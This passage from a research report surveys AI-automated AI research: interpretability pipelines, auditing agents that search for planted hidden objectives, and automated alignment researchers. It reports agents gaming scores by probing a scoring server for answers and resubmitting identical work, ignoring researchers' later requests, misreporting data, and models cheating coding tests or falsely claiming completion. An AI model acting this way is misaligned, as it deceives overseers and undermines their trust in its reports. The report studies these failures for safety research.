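where a is the importance of code. If code and other work matter equally (a = 0.5) and other work stays the same, 8 times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research, and 45 times as much gives 6.7 times. Better models also require computing power. If research and computing power matter equally too, and computing power stays the same, 6.7 times as much research gives progress 2.6 times as fast. So even if every line is as useful as the lines people used to write, a 45-fold rise might do little more than double the rate of progress. METR considers anything from about 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

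The exponents in this calculation are illustrative, and its result doesn't show that the code caused the progress. If nostalgebraist is right, progress might have doubled with far less code. Also, some of the code from the third quarter will only affect models that Anthropic has not yet released. The ratio does rule out the simple reading of the filing that 45 times as much code means 45 times as much progress.

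### Whether the bottlenecks will last

Amdahl's law implies that as agents speed up some parts of research, the remaining parts will increasingly limit the overall pace. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against a limit at today's speed of research, but not at five times that speed.

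Economists and METR researchers led by Tom Cunningham calculate that AI can keep speeding up its own development only if each extra point on the ECI raises research effort by about 17%. The gains that companies report suggest only about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn reply that this calculation leaves out the gains from choosing better experiments. By their calculation, including those gains could make the process self-sustaining under most plausible assumptions, but only in a fully automated laboratory. The process would no longer sustain itself if a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments.

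Deciding what to work on is one of the jobs that may keep people involved, and TasteVal doesn't test it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published the next year. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model that found a better question than the researchers did would score lower for it.

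## Interpretability analyses produced in bulk

Automated systems already produce results by the million in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs by looking at their internals. Automated interpretability uses AI to explain a network's internal components, typically with a short description of each one, such as "month names in dates".

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these numbers, called its activation. Researchers explain a neuron by describing which text makes its activation high, what a high activation does to the model's output, or both. Most automated explanations describe only which text makes the activation high.

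Many neurons have no tidy explanation because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that breaks activations down into "features". Its encoder turns the activations h at one token into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then approximates h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

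where b is a constant, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction, a fixed list of numbers. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used autoencoders with up to about 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for one concept.

### The standard method

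The open-source pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built works in four steps:

- Collect: run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
- Explain: show a language model 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask for a description of the pattern.
- Predict: give a language model the description and some new excerpts, and ask where the feature will be active.
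- Score: compare the predictions with the real activations.

In the original version of the test, called simulation, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. Two versions that need less compute are now common. In detection, the model predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

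Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million features at $200. Scoring the explanations can cost more than generating them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), generating explanations for 540 features cost $5 and scoring them cost $45.

The method dates from May 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. The team found most of these high-scoring neurons not very interesting, and GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Sparse autoencoders then gave researchers many more components, which were easier to describe than neurons.

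### A high score for a wrong explanation

Suppose a feature is active wherever the letters "cat" appear, but the excerpts shown to the explainer are mostly about pets. It writes "cats, the animal". The usual test would use excerpts like those in the first two rows of this table:

| Five excerpts each | Is the feature active? | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| About cats | Yes | Yes |
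| On unrelated subjects | No | No |
| With words such as "copycat" | Yes | No |
| About kittens, without the letters "cat" | No | Yes |

The explanation is right on all of the first ten excerpts but only half of the full twenty, which is no better than guessing.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5, looking for a feature that represents cats, found one with an activation of 33 on a sentence about them. It rejected the feature after measuring activations of 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter". An automated pipeline can do the same if its test excerpts include cases for which rival explanations predict different activations.

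Pipelines often lack such tests. In late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, checked 50 feature explanations from the standard pipeline by hand, and 19 failed at least one of their criteria. Of those 19, seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was really about the output, two were false, and three were unclear or too long.

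Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability researchers to explain 27 features, using experiments as well as example texts. These explanations scored 58% on detection, while the pipeline's scored 85%. For one feature, the pipeline wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5%. A person added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The fuller description was probably harder for the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered the human explanations better, but they judged them by criteria they had set themselves.

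Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored the pipeline's explanations, so it may have made the same mistakes in both steps. Scores also depend on which excerpts are used for testing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen excerpts than on a mix that includes the strongest activations, though its features still scored higher than the alternatives.

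### Random networks

If good scores show that researchers have found something the model learned, a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of similar size, trained autoencoders on the randomized models, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

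The scores for the random and trained versions of the largest model overlapped, but the random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. As a control, the team fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random network can score well because it still passes on information about its input. If a feature is active only on the word "Tuesday", the explanation "the word Tuesday" is correct, even though the network has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual score does not reflect this difference.

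Some measures distinguish a trained model's features from a random model's better than automated explanations do. In *SAEBench* (2025), the trained model's features scored only slightly higher than the random model's on automated explanations, but much higher on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a given concept. The random model did better on one of the other tests.

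Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. They fixed either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions nearly matched fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
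|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with limited movement is only partly random, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves room to learn. Even so, a new autoencoder needs to clearly beat such a baseline before its scores count as evidence that it has found the model's own concepts.

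The same team made artificial data from 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally take as a good sign.

### Changing the component

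A feature can be active whenever the model discusses a subject without having any effect on what it writes. To find out, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes. In activation steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations:

h ← h + αd

where α sets the strength of the push. If d really represents Portuguese, a moderate push should make the model answer an English question in Portuguese.

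OpenAI had warned that its explanations of neurons described only correlations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested them and found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates. Interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they had the causal role the explanations implied.

Conversely, a feature can have a clear effect but no simple trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation, but an explanation of what activates it scored only 0.6 on detection. They therefore added a score for how well an explanation matches the text the model writes with the feature turned up. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that explains both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output.

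### Agents that choose their own experiments

In the standard pipeline, people decide in advance which evidence to give the explainer. An interpretability agent can choose its own experiments, so it could in principle catch mistakes like the one about cats.

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave such an agent tools for testing hypotheses and steering the model. It averaged 82% across three tests, compared with 84% for the standard pipeline, but it wrote better explanations for some features that the pipeline had got wrong. It rarely used steering, because the results did not raise its score. In one case it tested four theories, then spent 45 attempts rewording its answer to gain 2%. This is a mild form of reward hacking. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the best-scoring answer beat both systems.

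The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, that comes to between $51,000 and $223,000, compared with about $26 at Paulo and colleagues' price for explanations without scoring.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe an agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them with targeted prompts. They report that, on models from the Gemma 2 family, the agent's explanations were better than those written in a single pass.

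Tan and colleagues reversed the task by giving ten agents a concept and asking each to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024. The agents could write test sentences and see which features were active. The team compared the agents' choices for 20 concepts with features that experts had selected.

Kimi K3 was the best agent at separating texts about the concept from similar texts, scoring 92.9 out of 100 against the experts' 98.9. The gap was wider on steering, where the best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.5 and the experts scored 57.8. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in causal validation, but their set-up did not let the agents steer the model before choosing features. Some of the experts' features also came from a public list of features known to steer well. The steering gap may therefore reflect the available tools as much as the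 agents' judgement.

The agents misread their own data, which is clearer evidence against them. In one run, Opus 5 chose a feature for Portuguese that was more active on an English translation (4.5) than on the Portuguese sentence (3.8). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. It chose one with an activation of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and called that activation negligible in its report.

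### Comparing agents with published findings

Human researchers have already explained parts of some small models, so an obvious way to test an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. They used six published studies of circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. The components are mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens. In the best-known example, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

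The agent received the list of components and had to work out what each one does, averaging 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did explanations produced in a single pass over a fixed set of results. The team then found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

Claude had memorised at least one of the answers, since it could list the components of the Mary and John circuit and their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also showed signs of having memorised them. For other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task itself. This was not obvious from the agent's work, because the agent did not mention recognising the circuit and mostly used different terms from the original paper.

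The team tested whether the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. An agent that relied only on memory would not have become less accurate. But the agent's accuracy when 60% or 70% of the results were scrambled could reflect either memory or an ability to find the pattern in the remaining results.

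The human answers were not fully reliable either. A published study described one attention head as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent graded against that description would have lost marks for correctly disputing it.

One proposed test needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, researchers should be able to swap their parameters without changing the model's output much, so a good analysis puts interchangeable heads in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups for the Mary and John circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On three of the five circuits tested, the agent's best run scored higher than the experts, though taking the best of 15 runs favours the agent. The test checks only the grouping,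 so it cannot detect a wrong description of what a group does.

### Checking whole studies

Some agents also plan a study, write the code and report the results. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator that reruns such work and tried it on 30 interpretability studies, 20 by agents and 10 by people. More than 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion with too little evidence.

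These rates make the problems look worse than they were. A single failed check in any of the evaluator's three runs counted as a failure, and many failures involved missing packages or software versions, which were also problems in studies done by people. But some failures affected the findings. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 that came out as 0.72 in the rerun, because the agent had used only some of the examples. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, who worked on the evaluator, also described agents claiming ablation studies that did not match the code.

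Human experts found 87 failures in the 30 studies. The evaluator found 67 of these and 51 others that the experts had missed, mostly ones that take a long time to check by hand. Each study had only one expert reviewer, who spent 2.2 hours on average and was also an author of the paper. The evaluator agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it could not run the code.

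### Finding planted behaviours

A more practical test of automated analysis is whether it can find something researchers have hidden in a model. In a 2025 exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed its automated graders would reward, even if undesirable. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with interpretability tools succeeded at a similar task in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. If runs were independent, 20 of them would have a 94% chance of including at least one success, but someone would still have to recognise which answer was right.

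*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) scaled this up to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret bias towards Russia. The models had also been trained not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each one and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary chat.

Sparse autoencoders made a clear difference in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had access to active autoencoder features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Two methods that only prompt the model in unusual ways each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

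The same pattern held across the benchmark. The best tool raised success to 58% by having a second model write varied openings, which the target continued without the usual chat format. Autoencoders helped little overall. Steering models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models generated false confessions, which the agent pursued. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

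Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often received useful evidence but did not benefit from it. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of competition problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces, so success in these exercises may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. A newer tool seems to show this difference. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They found that agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

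In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of tool on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has Claude Opus 4.6 or a similar model pick out surprising responses. An agent then edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

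For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 explanations of a program. It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The team then asked whether interpretability tools help an agent predict the results of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate when it was given autoencoder features, the new verbal descriptions, or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a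 night improving how the agent used the tools.

The verbal descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The tools also have little to add in this test, because the agent can already read every proposed cause in the prompt. They might help more with causes that leave no trace in the text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists making such tools clearly useful to agents as an open problem.

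Karvonen and colleagues' own system may be a better way to produce explanations in bulk. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2 and includes experiments that anyone can repeat. The team has produced thousands of investigations. It warns that many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so it relies on the measured effects of the edits. Models trained on these measurements got better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including on prompts from a source they had not seen in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

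## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Interpretability agents try to explain why a model behaves as it does. Alignment research also tries to change that behaviour so that AI systems do what people intend. An automated alignment researcher is a research agent that looks for ways to do this. In 2026, two teams in and around Anthropic and a third at Arcadia Impact gave groups of these agents a score to raise and let them try hundreds of methods.

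### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. Researchers study it as a small version of a future problem, in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model may copy its teacher's mistakes, or it may learn the task from the imperfect labels and outperform its teacher.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured this with a score called the performance gap recovered:

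PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 65%, the PGR is 0.25.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own workspace, and shared findings and code. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a score each time.

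Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. One of their simpler methods scored 0.68. It trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The two people were tuning older methods, while the agents could try anything. The agents could also use the test scores to choose between methods, so part of the 0.97 may be luck.

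The agents did best when each began from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In early trials, a fixed sequence of research steps also limited their progress.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and none of the researchers had predicted them:

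- On maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the student to choose it without using the teacher.
- On coding questions, where the student had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs against tests. They also grouped programs by which model had probably written them, because some models were right more often.
- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
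- Agents changed a single prediction, resubmitted the set and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

Some of these tricks would be sensible in another setting. Running a program is a good way to check whether it works, for example, but it reveals nothing about how to supervise a stronger model. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score.

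The stronger evidence that the agents had found something real comes from other datasets. The team applied two of the best chat methods to maths and coding, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about double the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse.

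A trial of one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, improved performance by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, and the best method has apparently not been tried at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they set up the trial poorly, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they started with.

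### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered many more problems. It used ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got one graphics processor and about 30 minutes of training.

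Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of their product for n benchmarks. Suppose one method closes 90%, 10% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 30% on each. The first has a higher ordinary average, 37% compared with 30%, but its geometric mean is only 21%, so the second scores higher. If a method brings no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

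The team also made the tricks from April harder to use. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't change individual answers. For each failure, the team held out another benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned, and stored its data under a user account the agents couldn't read.

Before training, an agent had to write a mini-paper that explained its method, reasoning and data, with at least five references and no results. The system then froze the text, so the agent could not change its rationale after receiving its score. One automated monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another rejected any method whose code differed materially from the paper's description.

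The agents typically tried 150 to 200 methods per failure. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The number of methods overstates the number of ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. Most of the agents' work went into refining an approach that people had already found.

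The methods may also have harmed the models' general performance. The team rejected any method that clearly reduced scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, but the samples were so small that only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points would count as clear. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The paper also appeared under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), without the word "reliably".

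### The comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The team then trained each method with three random seeds.

| Failure | Methods the agents tried | Gap closed by the agents' best | Gap closed by the best human idea |
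|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 10% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 23% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 12% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 0% |
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 0% |

The human figures do not account for the capability check, and the only human idea for power seeking failed that check. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

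Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. That limit mattered for the best human proposal for deception, which had the same core mechanism as the agents' winner. Both trained the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. The human proposal's author described its settings as starting values to tune, but had no chance to tune them.

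The other caveat is that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 50% of the gap, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score would be around 63%, while the best of six such methods would score about 56%. In a fresh test, the top-scoring method would score about 50% on average, the same as any single method.

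In this example, the larger number of attempts alone gives the agents a 7-point lead. That would be half of their actual lead on deception, but only a small part of their 57-point lead on jailbreaks. The true errors may be larger or smaller.

In a widely visible comparison, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%. This overstates the difference between them, because the 85% is an average of the best method from each run, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas.

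Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs that chose their own direction. When five agents each started from a different human idea, the variety disappeared within about 20 methods. This seems to conflict with the April result, where different starting points helped a lot. But the August agents all had a survey of published methods to draw on, and the April suggestions were looser than a finished proposal.

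These results concern ideas for reaching a goal that people had already set. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied how benchmarks are created and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Both findings could be true, since people had also chosen and checked the benchmarks for the August runs.

### What the later attempts added

The team tested the winning methods on something less like a benchmark using Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations and talks to the model under test. A judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The winning methods made the models safer on almost every failure. Nobody had used these ratings to choose the methods, so picking methods that scored well by luck did not inflate them.

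For two failures, the team also audited methods from other parts of the ranking:

| Method | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Top of the lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower ratings are better. A mid-ranked method already gave nearly all the improvement, and the lowest-ranked deception method was worse than no training. Chen and colleagues caution that eight methods are too few to show that the gains level off. If they do, much of the later competition for first place raised scores without making the models safer.

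Progress also levelled off in longer runs on larger models. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best accepted method with 80 hours left, and none of their 112 further submissions improved on it.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agent was trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, while Anthropic's production training has to cover much more than ten failures. The experiment is early evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, but it does not show that 2,400 examples could replace full production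 training.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026, Arcadia Impact described three runs in which four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. Each submission contained a hypothesis and a result, and a typical run produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. To find out what the agents were doing, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy about its goal. Another model then rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. The team treats the answers as clues because an agent could lie when interviewed.

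In the first run, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing member. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused. The interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its work to copy a competitor and another was optimising the held-out score directly. A third had decided that the differences between top scores were mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. The run was still fairly successful, but the researcher had missed some of the ways the agents got their scores.

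The most successful run had a faulty metric. The agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and make it survive further training. Their methods reached the maximum score almost at once, so the leaderboard could no longer rank them. The agents then devised harder tests and used them to develop a method that worked. In a second run with one agent fewer, they did much the same. The team thinks the agents were free to pursue the real aim because they could no longer raise the score. They could still measure their progress with the harder tests, though.

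The third task was to write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. The language models that judged the post were inconsistent, giving the same content 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents noticed this and began resubmitting identical work until it got a high score, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. In effect, they were deliberately exploiting the selection bias shown in the example of 150 equal methods.

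The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring and offered a draft written by a person, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. They put their original instruction, to maximise the score, ahead of the later requests. After a restart cleared its memory, one agent started collecting data from an online forum, but it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

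The first attempt at this task used Claude Fable 5, and a longer repeat with Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same behaviour, so it was not limited to one model. The task may have encouraged the behaviour, because the agents had to argue for a fixed conclusion, which could have suggested to them that honest evidence didn't matter much. The three runs also differed in subject and difficulty, so they can't show how much of the contrast came from the scoring.

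### When many attempts led to useful results

A measurable goal helped most when it combined several measurements. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents tried to improve results on a single prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it worsened results on a third. Three more teams, each working on one jailbreak benchmark, proposed a total of 1,188 methods. The winning methods brought almost no average improvement on tests the teams had not optimised for.

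Scoring also has to account for methods that make a model look safer by making it less helpful. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6, while a rejected one scored 48.0. The rejected model looked safer partly because it refused more harmless requests. Without a separate check for this, the rejected method would have ranked above the accepted one.

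Hidden tests are most useful when they lack the patterns that agents can exploit in the visible tests. In the April study, some of the shortcuts for maths and coding also worked on harder questions that the team had set aside, because both sets contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

Records matter because a good score doesn't show how an agent got it. In the August study, monitors read the agents' work and reasoning and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same model to try for a better score. Only one flagged method was among the top three methods for its failure, and none was a reported winner. The real rate may be higher because the monitors and agents were all Claude models and may share blind spots. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current research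 agents are not good enough at locating such hacks.

People therefore still need records they can read. The August mini-papers gave them a short account of each method before anyone knew the result. Arcadia's agents wrote in jargon that became harder to understand as a run went on, and the team had trouble confirming even the work that seemed reasonable.

Many alignment problems don't yet offer these conditions. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only after days of work, so an agent can't test a new idea every half hour. Agents in TasteVal also chose experiments less efficiently when they could not see a reliable score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that research people can judge only by reading an argument may contain systematic errors that nobody detects.

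## What large volumes of alignment research can show about safety

The experiments with automated alignment researchers each produced scores on particular tests. Before releasing a model, a developer needs an overall safety assessment, a judgement based on many pieces of evidence about how likely the model is to be safe. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that a large body of research by agents could make such an assessment look convincing when it is badly wrong.

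### The argument

The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. People start with an agent they trust, use it to assess a slightly more capable one, and continue up to systems far more capable than themselves. It assumes that no agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own, so the argument is about mistakes and not sabotage. It runs as follows:

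1. Researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable model is safe, because they would have to let it do serious harm if it chose to. They rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and readings of a model's internals.
2. Someone has to judge what each proxy implies about real use. This is a "fuzzy" task, meaning that it has no clear standard for a right answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. In others, people's judgement is systematically wrong.
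3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgements will repeat the flaws, and reviewers with the same flaws won't notice.
4. Even if every study is correct, the assessment will be overconfident if it treats the studies as more independent than they are.
5. The developer may then release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

The first step is fairly uncontroversial. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri, the auditing tool in its August study, as only proxies for real-world misalignment. The third step has less evidence behind it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from spring 2026 on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but anyone who knows the task is impossible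 can catch it. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with later mistakes that are harder for people to catch.

### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to spot

People's alignment research contains undetected mistakes too. The paper gives five reasons to expect more trouble with research by agents:

- Optimisation pressure: developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss.
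- Unfamiliar mistakes: an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on. A reviewer may not think to check for this.
- Correlation: agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to share mistakes.
- Volume: agents can produce far more studies, with more possible connections between them, and reviewers have to hurry.
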